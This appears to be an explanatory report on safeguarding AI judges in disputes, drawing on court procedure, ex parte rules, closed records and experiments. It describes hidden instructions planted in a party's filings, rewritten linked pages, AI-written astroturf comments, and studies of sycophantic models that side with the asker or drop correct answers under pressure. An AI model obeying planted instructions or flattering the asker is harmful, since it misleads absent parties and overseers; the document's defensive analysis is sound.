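The warning said the record was incomplete and might omit replacements. It restored nearly all the lost catches for three of the models, though the evidence for Claude was weaker because it had lost fewer. Describing the record as an unverified note from an automated tool also helped the same three.

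The warning that produced this gain also caused new errors. The researchers included 48 standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced, and that the record correctly listed as in force. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of these when it had the record alone, but it flagged eight when the warning was added, the same number as when it had no record. The models seem to have gone back to judging from the documents alone, even where the record was right.

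Shah and colleagues suggest that their warning may have worked better than the one about earlier scores because it named a specific, true defect and because the models could see evidence that contradicted the record. This resembles the wiretap experiment, in which jurors discounted a recording more readily when the judge called it unreliable. But the experiments differ in so many other ways that they can't show whether the stated reason made the difference.

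### When to write "ignore this"

The warning that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested added only about 6% to the amount of text processed. An instruction is most useful when the material has to stay in the file. If the homeowner's email contains both her $25,000 offer and the date she first complained about the crack, the operator can delete the offer and keep the date. But sometimes a single sentence is proper evidence on one point and improper on another, and a limiting instruction may be the only practical option.

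An operator who tells a model to ignore material should explain what is wrong with it. For example, the instruction could say "The contractor's trade group wrote this page, and neither the contract nor the building code adopts it" instead of just "ignore page 7", so that the model can check the reason against the file. The operator should also test the wording on the model that will decide the case, and count the errors the warning introduces as well as those it corrects, because a warning can make a model distrust good evidence or overcorrect.

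An instruction can't be the main safeguard, because someone has to notice the problem before they can write one. Nobody would tell an AI judge to ignore a planted page they believed was neutral. Even an instruction that targets the right material may leave some of its influence in place, as happened with GPT-4.1, and the judge's written reasons may not reveal the remaining influence.

Once someone has identified the material, removing it and starting a new session is usually safer than telling the judge to ignore it. Wistrich and colleagues recommend that a judge who supervises settlement talks should not decide the same case, which can be hard to arrange in a small court. An AI judge needs only a second session. It can read the homeowner's email and rule her offer inadmissible in one session, then decide the $40,000 claim in another, using a file that never contained the offer.

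## Sequestration and the closed record

Deleting the homeowner's settlement offer from the file fixes a mistake after someone has noticed it. Sequestration is supposed to prevent such mistakes by keeping jurors away from outside people and information until they reach a verdict.

### What sequestration involves

Sequestered jurors usually live together in a hotel, where officers control what they read and watch and who can contact them. Welty's *Jury Sequestration* describes a milder form, in which jurors sleep at home but are isolated during the trial day. In some federal cases, according to U.S. Courts, the hotel's location is secret, and officers collect the jurors from changing places in changing vehicles. These measures guard against threats and bribes as well as news. Judges can also combine the two forms. In the 2021 trial of Derek Chauvin for the murder of George Floyd, the jurors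 went home at night until deliberations began, then stayed together until the verdict.

The trial judge usually decides whether to sequester a jury, though a few states, such as Missouri, have required it in death penalty cases. Appeal courts rarely interfere. In one North Carolina capital case, both the prosecution and the defence asked for sequestration because of news about another execution. The judge refused, and the state's highest court agreed that any effect of the news on either side was speculative. Welty, who teaches criminal law in North Carolina, could not recall any sequestered jury there. He found a study reporting that juries were sequestered in 24% of trials nationally, but suspected it used an unusually broad definition.

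### Why courts gave it up

American courts once sequestered juries routinely. In the early nineteenth century, many felony trials had one or two witnesses and took a few hours, and a bailiff watched the jurors whenever they left the jury box (King 1996, *Juror Delinquency in Criminal Trials in America, 1796-1996*). As trials lengthened to days and then weeks, the practice became harder to defend. A New York court complained in 1859 that sequestration would drive away the most reliable jurors and leave the work to people who couldn't afford the fine for staying away. When women began serving in many states in the 1920s, some bailiffs hung sheets across the sleeping quarters. By the 1940s, in cases without a possible death sentence, most states let jurors go home until deliberations began.

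New York kept mandatory sequestration the longest. Until 1995, it required sequestration during deliberations in felony trials unless the defendant waived it, at a cost of about $4 million a year. The legislature then temporarily let judges send deliberating jurors home in all but the most serious felony cases, and required the courts to report on the effects. From 30 May 2001, judges could do so in every criminal trial (Del Giudice 2011, *People v Taylor*).

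Lippman's official report on the first stage, *Separation and Sequestration of Deliberating Juries in Criminal Trials*, put the savings at over $1.85 million. This included about $1.4 million for security, mostly overtime, $412,000 for hotels and $35,000 for meals. The extra mistrials that opponents had predicted did not happen. People whose family or religious obligations kept them from staying away overnight could now serve, which made juries more representative.

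Del Giudice, a trial judge in Brooklyn, later called the practical value of sequestration "inconsequential". The evidence doesn't quite support that. New York looked at mistrials and jury tampering, which come to light only when someone notices a problem, so it would have missed a juror who went home, read about the case and kept quiet. The first stage also left out the most serious crimes, where a defendant has the most reason to tamper with a jury.

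There is almost no direct evidence that sequestration improves verdicts. New York's change is about the closest thing to a test, but it did not measure whether verdicts were right. Experiments on pretrial publicity suggest that keeping news from jurors could matter, but sequestration usually starts after they have read some of it.

### What it does to jurors

Evidence of harm is also mostly anecdotal. The jurors in O.J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial were sequestered for 265 days and once revolted against the restrictions. Sequestering them cost nearly $3 million, and Los Angeles County had not sequestered another jury by the time of the 2011 trial of Michael Jackson's doctor. Jurors who resent being shut in may take it out on one side, or give in to the majority so they can go home. Sequestered jurors also spend their days with court officers, whom they may associate with the prosecution.

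Sequestered jurors live together, which can undermine the rule against discussing a case early. G. Thomas Munsterman, a jury specialist, told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that the Simpson jurors could sense one another's reactions without saying anything forbidden, for instance from a raised eyebrow after a long day of the coroner's testimony. He thought their deliberations had in effect begun long before the judge sent them out. His account doesn't show how often sequestration changes a verdict.

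The potential benefit of sequestration depends partly on how often unsequestered jurors break the rules. In 1995, King surveyed 562 trial judges about juror misconduct they had discovered before a verdict in the previous three years. Together, the judges had held between 26,060 and 40,426 jury trials.

| What jurors did | Judges who reported at least one case | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed the evidence with each other too early | 22% | 515 |
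| Talked to people outside the jury | 20% | 295 |
| Considered material that was not in evidence | 20% | 200 |
| Started or failed to report contact with the press, parties or witnesses | 13% | 158 |
| Visited the scene against instructions | 7% | 47 |

Even the most common of these breaches came up in at most about 2% of trials. The outside material included dictionaries, depositions the court had not admitted, and a Bible. The judges ordered new trials for misconduct in only 51 cases.

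King thinks these figures are too low, because judges don't find out about all juror misconduct. She cites an older survey of about 250 jurors in New Mexico, 65% of whom felt that jurors had at least sometimes considered evidence that was missing from the trial or withheld from it. The question was vague, but 65% is far higher than the judges' figures. King's survey also predates smartphones, which let a juror look up a defendant in seconds. Sequestration would prevent such searches if officers took the phones away, but it would do little to stop jurors from discussing the evidence with each other too early.

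### Judges may not do their own research

Courts tell judges not to look for facts on their own, rather than sequestering them. Rule 2.9(C) of the American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, which states can adopt or change, forbids judges to investigate the facts of a case independently. They may consider only the evidence presented and facts subject to judicial notice, which a court accepts without proof because they are generally known and beyond reasonable dispute. The American Judicature Society (2012) reports that the ban began as commentary on the 1990 code and that the bar association made it part of the rule itself in 2007, adding that it covers electronic sources.

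The association's Formal Opinion 478, issued in 2017, applies the rule to the internet. Judges may look up law that the parties failed to cite. But ABA Journal's *May judges search the internet for facts?* explains that they generally may not search for "adjudicative facts", which concern the parties themselves, such as who did what, when and why. They also may not ask a clerk or intern to search for them, according to ABA Journal's *Opinion warns against judges doing online research on facts related to cases*. However, Pileggi (2018) points out in *ABA Issues Opinion on Judges' Use of Internet for Factual Research* that many states have not adopted the rule and that the code for federal judges has no similar provision.

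In the $40,000 dispute, a judge following the opinion could check whether the building code limits crack width, because that is a question of law. She could not read online reviews by the contractor's other customers. The trade group's standard is harder to classify. If neither the code nor the contract adopts it, the parties could reasonably dispute it, so a careful judge would ask them for evidence.

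An AI judge with web search does by default what the rule forbids, because it reads the pages it finds before either party knows about them. A search for the contractor's registered address might also return his reviews. If a human judge uses such a system, the search tool does research that Opinion 478 says she can't give to a clerk.

Guidance from American court leaders goes further. According to *AI & the courts*, published by the National Center for State Courts, anything an AI system generates could arguably count as information from outside the case, so relying on it might breach both the research ban and the rule on ex parte contact. Read broadly, that would cover even a model with no search tool, because such a model still draws on its training.

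The Model Code applies to judges, so it doesn't directly govern a chatbot that advises on a dispute. But the homeowner needs the same chance to respond to what the chatbot finds.

### Building a closed record

An operator can give an AI judge something like sequestration and the research ban together. It takes four steps.

1. The operator lists every document the AI judge will receive, including the operator's own instructions, and sends the list to both parties. A digital fingerprint of each file shows whether anyone has changed it since.
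2. The operator turns search off, or limits it to approved sources such as the official text of the building code. Any page the search adds goes on the list, and the parties get time to answer it. The software must also refuse to open links inside the filings. Otherwise the contractor could link to a harmless page and rewrite it after the homeowner has checked it.
3. The case starts in a new session with memory switched off. Otherwise, if an arbitrator had used the same account to complain about builders who cut corners, saved notes of that conversation could turn up in this case.
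4. The operator disconnects email, chat, shared folders and any other tool that could bring in a message. The parties can then reach the AI judge only through filings that the other side also receives.

The operator should also save the exact text the model received, because a list shows only what was supposed to go in.

The main cost of a closed record is that the AI judge may lack something it needs.

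### When the AI judge sees too little

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured this drawback on seven public sets of test questions. AI judges looked for errors in text that other models had written, and the researchers varied only what the judges could see.

In one example, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not give the cost. An AI judge that saw only this careful-sounding answer checked it three times and found nothing wrong. When the same judge also saw the passages, it found that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

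Using a more expensive model as the judge did not make up for missing source text. One test compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on a scale where guessing would earn 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source text, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it.

Kumar and colleagues also tested two models that had to answer questions themselves, which is closer to deciding a case.

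| Material the model received | Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers | Claude Haiku 4.5, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 44.6% |
| Irrelevant material | 20.0% | 20.4% |
| Half the relevant material | 78.0% | 81.2% |
| All the relevant material | 92.6% | 94.8% |

Irrelevant material was worse than none, so it isn't safe for an operator to put everything into the file. The harm depended on the type of material, though. When the researchers placed the right source among ten unrelated documents, the share of errors the judges found fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points. When they supplied a plausible but wrong document of the same length, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. An outdated edition of the building standard might cause similar harm, because it looks like the right document.

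The judges found 98% as many errors with the most relevant 11% of the source as with the full text. In that experiment, the relevant part was the text nearest to the claims the judge was checking. If an operator's software trimmed the file in the $40,000 dispute to the pages nearest the contractor's claims, it could drop the email in which the homeowner raised a defect that the contractor never mentions. In a dispute, the selection would have to cover both sides' claims, and both sides should be able to see what it left out.

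Missing material can also do harm when one model reviews another's draft. In a test of following instructions, a model's first answers met 84% of the requirements. After the model revised them on the advice of a judge that had not seen the task, they met only 70%. When the model was told to revise without any advice, its answers met 87%. Even a judge that saw the user's request, but not the detailed requirements, did nearly as much damage. A second model that checks a draft award should therefore have the same record as the model that wrote it.

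These tests involved checking text and answering questions, not deciding disputes. Kumar and colleagues also recorded 83 specific predictions in advance, and of the 81 they tested, only 32 met the standard they had set. Most of the numerical predictions from their theory failed, so the measurements are more useful than the theory.

### When the record is out of date

A closed record can also be wrong because the law or a standard has changed since someone compiled it. An experiment by Shah and colleagues on replaced internet standards tests this. When the record of replacements was correct, the four models each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. They did much worse when a faulty record listed half of the replaced standards as "in force".

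The researchers also tried the wording "no replacement recorded", which was true but barely helped. Of the 24 outdated citations affected, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 6 and Gemma 4 26B caught none. An incomplete record can therefore mislead an AI judge even if everything in it is accurate.

These errors would be hard for a human reviewer to spot. With the "in force" wording, nearly all the missed citations came with no comment. The researchers then gave the models the option to report disagreements between the record and the documents. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 citations, and the other models for three at most. The option is easy to add but seems to help only some models.

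The models could see both the old and the new standard, which a closed record might not allow. They also did better when the two titles were nearly identical. Working from the documents alone, Claude caught 30 of 33 replacements with similar titles but only 7 of 15 with different ones. If the file in the $40,000 dispute contained only an old crack standard, the AI judge would have nothing to compare it with. The old standard might still be the right one if it was in force when the parties signed their contract. The models handled dates well, wrongly objecting to a standard that was current on the relevant date in at most 3 of 48 cases.

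Before closing the record, the operator should check whether each law and standard in it applied on the relevant date, and write down when and where they checked. The AI judge also needs a way to ask for a missing document. It could send the request to both parties, who could then supply the document or object. Opinion 478 has a similar safeguard for human judges, who must tell the parties before taking judicial notice of online court records.

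### What isolation leaves in place

A closed record does not remove what a model learned in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 44.6% of Kumar and colleagues' questions correctly without any material, so it probably drew on its training for many of them. An AI judge needs some of this knowledge, such as what a foundation is. But the same training may contain stories about dishonest builders, or a planted claim about cracks, and turning off search does not remove their influence.

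Isolation also doesn't protect the AI judge from the parties' own filings. The contractor's cover letter is on the approved list, so the judge will read any hidden instruction inside it. Closing the record can also make his filings more influential, because the judge has less to check them against. Suppose he files an expert report saying that 5 mm cracks are normal, while the homeowner, who has no lawyer, files only photographs. An AI judge with access to the building code could still find a legal limit that helps her. But if the answer depends on engineering studies that neither side filed, the judge can't use them to challenge the contractor's expert. Courts accept this risk because each side can submit its own evidence, but that opportunity helps less when a party doesn't know what evidence she needs.

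## Private contact with the decision-maker, and lobbying

An operator can block private messages in the $40,000 dispute, but other decision-makers have to stay reachable. An agency writing a rule for all builders needs information from people in the trade, and some of them will speak frankly only in private. American courts and agencies have spent decades working out when private contact spoils a decision and when it is a normal part of government. Operators of AI judges have to make the same distinction.

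### Two harms in one television case

In 1957 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, moved a television channel from Springfield, Illinois, to St. Louis. Harry Tenenbaum, who ran a St. Louis company that stood to gain, visited the commissioners privately in their offices while the case was pending. He also took each of them to lunch and gave each a turkey in both 1955 and 1956. Ten days before the decision, and seven weeks after the deadline for comments, he sent every commissioner a letter. In it he argued that the channel would reach 166,700 more Illinois homes from St. Louis than from Springfield, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Sangamon Valley Television Corp. v. United States* (1959).

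The first harm was to the companies that wanted to keep the channel in Springfield. Their main and strongest argument was that the move would deprive Illinois of its fair share of service, and the letter countered it. The companies could not question the figure because they did not know about it.

The second harm was to judicial review. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, had already upheld the move as a reasoned decision after a full hearing. The visits became known only later, through testimony to Congress, so the court had reviewed the agency's reasons using a record that omitted part of what the commissioners had heard.

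The contractor could do both kinds of harm by telling the AI judge, through a chat box, that a building inspector had privately approved his work. The homeowner would have no chance to ask for the inspector's name, and a court reviewing the award might find no mention of an inspector in the file.

### The ban in formal proceedings

Some federal statutes require an agency to hold a trial-like hearing and decide on the record. In those cases, section 557(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the main law on how federal agencies make decisions, bans ex parte contact. Under the text in the Office of the Federal Register's *Administrative Procedure Act*, an "interested person outside the agency" may not communicate about the merits with an agency member, an administrative law judge or any employee likely to take part in the decision, and those officials may not start such a conversation.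 The ban starts no later than the notice of the hearing, or earlier for someone who knows that the notice is coming.

An official who receives a forbidden message must put it on the public record, along with any replies and a memo of anything said aloud. If a party knowingly broke the rule, the agency can require it to explain why it should not lose its claim.

The statute covers anyone who knowingly causes a private communication to reach an agency official. That arguably includes a company that writes to an agency's AI system expecting the system to pass the company's argument on to officials in a summary. The ban might not cover a message to the AI system itself, because Congress wrote it for people and an AI system is neither a member nor an employee of an agency. An agency could remove the doubt by stating in its own rules that a message to its AI system counts as a message to the officials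 who use it.

### How courts widened the ban and then narrowed it

Most federal rules come from informal rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone and issues a final rule. The APA does not ban ex parte contact in this process. The FCC argued in *Sangamon* that moving a channel was rulemaking, so Tenenbaum's visits did not invalidate the move. The court held that, whatever the proceeding was called, companies were competing for "a valuable privilege", and fairness required the agency to settle their dispute in the open.

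In 1977 the court went further. The FCC had limited the films and sports that pay television could show, after months of private meetings with the industries involved. During the last five months, when the record should have been closed, broadcasters met FCC staff about 18 times, cable companies nine times, film and sports interests five times each, and public-interest groups not at all. Tentative decisions leaked after each closed session, and lobbyists rushed to change them. When the court asked for details, the FCC produced more than 60 pages that did not show what people had said.

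In *Home Box Office, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the D.C. Circuit called it intolerable that there might be one record for the public and the court and another for the commission and insiders. Even a full account of the private meetings would not have been enough, because opponents had not tested the claims made there. The court held that once an agency has published a proposed rule, officials should refuse to discuss it privately with interested parties. If they do have such a contact, they should immediately put a copy or summary in the public file. Earlier conversations could generally stay private unless the agency based its rule on them.

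This ban seemed to cover every informal rulemaking, but another panel of the same court narrowed it within the year. In *Action for Children's Television v. FCC* (1977), a campaign group objected that the FCC's chairman had met broadcasters privately before the agency decided against new rules on children's programmes. An earlier chairman had also met the campaign group. The D.C. Circuit asked where a duty to record everything would stop. It suggested that officials might have to summarise every newspaper editorial they read, or their "evening-hour ruminations", and then take a lie-detector test to prove the summary was complete. The court limited the ban to rulemakings with competing claims to a valuable privilege, where the risk of unfair advantage justifies the burden of recording contacts.

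The following year the Supreme Court told federal courts not to impose procedures on agencies beyond those in the APA. The most detailed defence of private contact came in the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set limits on pollution from coal-fired power plants, and an environmental group complained about nine meetings held after the comment period closed. The coal industry, a senator and President Carter had all joined the lobbying. The court reasoned that judges need to be insulated from such contact, but that unelected policymakers get much of their legitimacy from being open to the public. It added that informal contact gives them information and builds support for the eventual rule.

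The judges accepted that this could bring back the problem of two records. They answered that the Clean Air Act lets the EPA base a rule only on information in its public file. Conversations of central importance may therefore have to go into the file, though the EPA has discretion over which ones qualify. It also helped that the environmental group had attended the main industry meeting and sent a detailed rebuttal two weeks later.

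That safeguard works only if an agency's published reasons are its real ones. The Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Upholds NSPS for Coal-Fired Plants* (1981) reports an estimate by people closely involved in the events that this is probably true of 99 rulemakings in 100, though they had little reason to say otherwise. An AI judge's written reasons may also omit what influenced it.

### Three classes of contact

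The FCC now sorts its proceedings into the three classes below, as set out in its *When are Ex Parte Presentations Allowed?* The last column applies these classes to AI systems.

| Class | Private contact on the merits | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Free, with no notice afterwards | A system that collects ideas before anyone has proposed a rule |
| Permit-but-disclose | Allowed if a copy or summary goes into the record | A system that advises an agency on a general building standard |
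| Restricted | Generally banned unless the other parties get a copy or can attend | A system that decides the $40,000 dispute |

Most informal rulemaking at the Federal Communications Commission is "permit-but-disclose", meaning that private contact is allowed but must be disclosed. Whoever made the argument must file it within two business days and list everyone at the meeting. The eCFR's *Permit-but-disclose proceedings* requires more than a list of topics, and generally more than a one- or two-sentence summary. Nearly all contact stops shortly before the commission votes.

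The FCC treats contested licence applications as restricted. It does the same for disputes over which town gets a broadcast channel, even though these are formally rulemaking, and so applies the lesson of *Sangamon* in its rules. Under the eCFR's *Restricted proceedings*, an applicant with no opponent may talk freely to the FCC until someone objects. The commission can also relax the restrictions in a case that mainly concerns broad policy rather than the rights of particular parties.

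In a 2014 recommendation, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, found that private meetings allow a franker exchange than written comments, satisfy people's wish to be heard, and may be the only way to obtain sensitive information. It also found that some groups get, or seem to get, more access than others, and that secret information prevents opponents from replying and courts from properly reviewing the decision. It advised agencies to leave contact unrestricted before they propose a rule, and afterwards to publish who met whom, when, where and what they said. Significant new information that arrives after the comment period closes may justify reopening it.

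An AI system that decides between named parties therefore needs a ban on private contact, because such contact helps one side against the other. A system that advises on policy should hear from many people, so a disclosure rule suits it better than a ban. Suppose the contractor's trade group wants the state to write its 5 mm crack limit into the building code. The group should be free to argue for the limit to the state's AI advisor, as long as everyone can see the argument, but it should not be able to send the same argument privately to the AI judge deciding its member's case.

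Some systems fall between the two. An AI advisor that designs the scoring rules for a public contract is formally making policy, but if only two firms can realistically win, its choice of rules may decide which one wins. The operator should classify the system by who stands to gain, as the court did in *Sangamon*.

### Letting the other side see it first

The objection in *Action for Children's Television* was that nobody can record everything that reaches an official's mind. The operator of an AI judge can record most of what reaches the model by logging the exact text it receives. The log would omit only what the model learned in training, much as an agency's file omits an official's education.

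Software can also improve on the FCC's timing. A commissioner hears the argument on Tuesday, and the public may not read the summary until Thursday. The software around an AI judge can hold the contractor's message, send it to the homeowner, and wait for her reply before showing both to the model, so that she can answer the argument before it has any effect.

The log should also cover what the AI judge tells the parties, since section 557(d) bans private contact in both directions. When one party asks a question, the AI judge should send any answer to both sides. If it privately told the contractor which of his invoices looks weakest, he would get the same advantage that leaks gave the lobbyists in *Home Box Office*.

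Questions about procedure can have their own channel, although an argument can easily get into an administrative message. The FCC gives examples in its guidance on letters from members of Congress. A letter may ask about the status of an application and complain that it has taken too long. Asking for a decision by the end of the year because the applicant has business plans is an ex parte presentation, and so is attaching the applicant's "fact sheet" to a status inquiry.

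In the $40,000 dispute, a separate program with no connection to the model that decides could use the case calendar to answer questions about deadlines. A filter that separates procedural messages from those about the merits will make mistakes, so the program should copy every message to the other side. Copying takes almost no effort, and without it a wrongly sorted message could carry a private argument to the judge.

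Some material is confidential, such as the contractor's profit margins. The FCC lets people request confidentiality and file a redacted copy for the public. That works for policy advice, but in a dispute the homeowner needs to see anything the ruling relies on. If the contractor won't show her the figures, the AI judge shouldn't see them either.

### Operators, vendors and advertisers

People other than the parties can also reach an AI judge. The operator writes its instructions, the vendor supplies and updates the model, and an advertiser might pay for a place in its search results. Any of them could favour one side without sending a message about a particular case. If the operator mainly sells software to builders, a standing instruction to give great weight to industry standards would help the contractor, and every other builder, without naming anyone. A ban on private contact about the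 merits might not cover such an instruction.

*Sierra Club v. Costle* offers a partial guide. The court allowed an undocketed meeting between the EPA and the President because he is responsible for coordinating policy across the government, but suggested that the answer might differ if such a meeting had supplied data that the rule was based on. An operator likewise has to set general policy, such as which law applies and how to format an award, but it shouldn't supply facts or views about the contractor's case. Even general instructions should be public, because the parties didn't choose the operator the way voters chose the President.

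A vendor is outside the agency, but it may not be an "interested person" under section 557(d) unless it stands to gain from the result. A developer that supplies the AI tool an agency uses to draft rules on AI is a clearer case. A post in the Yale Journal on Regulation describes a comment in which the advocacy group Governing for Impact asked a federal agency whether it had used AI to write a proposed rule, which product it had chosen, and how it had selected and bought it. The group also asked about fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. The answers would show who could have influenced the tool, but not whether anyone did.

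The operator of an AI judge should disclose any financial tie to a party or its industry, publish the judge's instructions, keep the same model version throughout a case, and log any access by the vendor's staff. Paid placement has no proper use in such a system. People reading search results can see the word "sponsored" and discount the link, but a paid page may reach the model as plain text without that label. The operator of an AI policy advisor could allow sponsored research if it names the sponsor beside every use.

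### Lobbying through the comment file

Agencies that receive comments from many people now use AI to read them. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told Government Executive (2026) that contractors once photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces by hand, and that software now does this quickly. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to analyse comments, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2025) reported that the EPA might use AI to help read and answer comments. According to the National Law Review, one EPA regional office is piloting AI to summarise comments and draft responses.

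AI summaries of public comments can bring back the two records of *Home Box Office* without any secret meeting. The public file contains every comment, but the official may read only the summary and never see a comment it leaves out. Former officials quoted in SEJ's summary warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI. An agency would be in a stronger position if it published the AI summary, linked each point to the comments behind it and gave people time to report omissions.

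Summaries also give lobbyists a new target, because a campaign can send thousands of comments to make a summary show overwhelming opposition. The best-documented recent case involved human decision-makers, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles. In June 2025 the board voted on fees to discourage gas furnaces and water heaters. The district received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. Most items on the board's agenda get fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the proposal by seven votes to five.

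*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology, reports that staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the comments sent in their names. Five replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 comments were false. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but the board had other reasons for caution, including a federal prosecutor's threat to sue. The consultant behind the campaign said it had helped real residents object to high costs. State lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate (CleanTechnica, *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*, 2026).

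Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several communities receiving large numbers of apparently fake comments against renewable energy.

A lobbyist could sometimes have inflated the number of public comments without writing the extra ones. Until September 2026, the form on Regulations.gov, the federal government's comment site, asked people who attached a file how many persons or entities it represented. The site added any answer up to 999,999 to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a test in which they raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question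 on 4 September. An AI advisor that used the displayed total to measure public opinion would have repeated the error.

### Counting arguments instead of copies

Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the APA does not require agencies to consider the number of comments. Courts look at whether an agency dealt with the substance. The National Academy of Public Administration suggests that AI summaries could strengthen public confidence by showing that substance matters more than volume. Whether they do depends on how the software treats repetition.

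Older tools find form letters by matching their wording, but this method misses AI rewrites, as Metales and colleagues found with news articles. CiviClick advertises AI help with custom letters, and 20,000 of these may look like 20,000 independent opinions. A sorting tool therefore needs to compare the claims in the letters.

Suppose the state proposes a 2 mm limit on cracks and receives 20,000 comments against it, all from one campaign, and 40 in favour. The software would first break each comment into its claims, the evidence for them and the change it requests, then group comments that make the same claim on the same evidence. The 20,000 might reduce to three arguments, about cost, a shortage of inspectors and the harmlessness of small cracks. The 40 might contain five, including a study of water damage. The official would then have eight arguments to answer, each linked to the comments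 that made it, rather than a tally suggesting that 99.8% of the public opposed the limit.

The number of comments making each argument should go in a separate field that is withheld from the model assessing the evidence. The official can still see it, because a high count may indicate that many people care about a proposal, and *Sierra Club v. Costle* treats responsiveness to the public as part of what makes regulation legitimate. But comment counts measure public opinion poorly even when every author is real, since people choose whether to write and campaigns choose whom to ask. A random survey of homeowners would measure support better.

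Grouping can also lose information. A homeowner may report that a 3 mm crack let water into a timber frame, but if the software files her comment under "cracks are harmful", the official never learns about the frame. AWS, which sells cloud computing to agencies, says that AI agents can recognise duplicate comments however people word them and still find unique ones. An agency should test this claim on its own files by hiding a few unusual comments in a large batch and checking whether they appear in the summary. Staff should also read a random sample from the largest groups, where a unique detail is easiest to miss.

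Once lobbyists know that the software counts arguments, they may have AI write 500 different weak ones. Grouping similar arguments then offers little protection, because these differ. The agency has to judge the evidence for each argument, and adding more unsupported claims should not strengthen a lobbyist's case.

### Who can afford to reply

Disclosure helps people only if they have the time and knowledge to use it, so on one view it mainly lets well-funded groups answer each other. In an FCC rulemaking, anyone who wants to respond has to watch the public file, read each new summary and write an answer. Just before a vote, replies to a late presentation may be due by the end of the next business day. A trade association can pay a lawyer to do this, but a homeowner with a job probably can't. AI widens the gap by letting the association file fifty polished memos for little more than the cost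 of one.

The objection is a good one, but secrecy would leave the homeowner worse off. Public-interest groups had no private meetings in the last months of the *Home Box Office* rulemaking, and a right to reply would at least have given them a chance to answer the industries that had them. It would be better to make replying easier. ACUS recommends that agencies consider holding a public meeting when they can't meet everyone who asks, and allowing a period for reply comments when many people want private meetings after the deadline. An operator can also limit the length and number of filings, and allow more time to answer longer ones. It can give both sides a free AI assistant that explains each filing and helps draft a response, as long as the assistant shares nothing with the AI judge.

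Length limits can be unfair to a party with a complicated case, which may need more pages than its opponent. The operator can let either side ask for more space, provided it sends the other side a copy of the request. The AI judge should also check unanswered claims against the evidence instead of treating silence as agreement. If the contractor files thirty pages about concrete and the homeowner answers only two of his points, she may have run out of time.

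## Sycophancy toward the person asking

Even if software copies every message to both sides, the wording of a question can still influence the answer. Suppose the contractor and the homeowner each give the same chatbot the same contract, photographs and emails. He asks "Am I owed this money?" and the chatbot answers that he finished the extension and can claim the full $40,000. She asks "Do I owe this?" and it answers that she owes nothing because of the crack. The answers conflict, even though both cite real pages of the file and neither person planted anything or tried to cheat.

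Leaning towards the asker like this is sycophancy, but agreement alone doesn't prove it, because the contractor may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

### Echoing, giving way and taking sides

Researchers use "sycophancy" for three behaviours that can occur separately, one of which is echoing the user's opinion. In a common test, the user gives a short biography that includes a view, then asks which of two positions the model supports. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three small open models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. The models took the user's side in 92–94% of the answers that reached a clear position. A model that ignored the biography would do so about half the time.

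Another form of sycophancy is giving way when someone objects. Yang and colleagues asked the same models questions in mathematics and medicine, then pressed them to give a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation. The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 43–68% of these tests. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which just adding "Are you sure?" made models reverse correct answers.

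The behaviour that matters most for an AI judge is taking the asker's side against someone absent. The asker can prompt this just by telling the story, without stating an opinion or objecting to anything. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Social Sycophancy*, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide whether the writer was in the wrong. Eight models cleared the writer in 42% of the cases where readers had blamed them, with a range of 18–65%. When one writer described leaving bags of rubbish hanging on a branch because the park had no bins, GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up.

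The absent person can't correct the story, and the model may not prompt the asker to imagine what that person would say. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that a sycophantic model mentioned the other person less than a non-sycophantic one did and was much less likely to suggest considering that person's perspective. In the $40,000 dispute, the contractor might never hear that the homeowner had complained about the crack before he sent his final invoice.

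### How training can reward agreement

Developers usually train a chatbot first to predict text, then on example conversations, and then on comparisons between answers. For the comparisons, people choose the better of two answers to the same question. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the chosen ones, often using a second model trained to predict people's choices. If people choose the agreeable answer slightly more often than they should, the training rewards agreement without anyone intending it.

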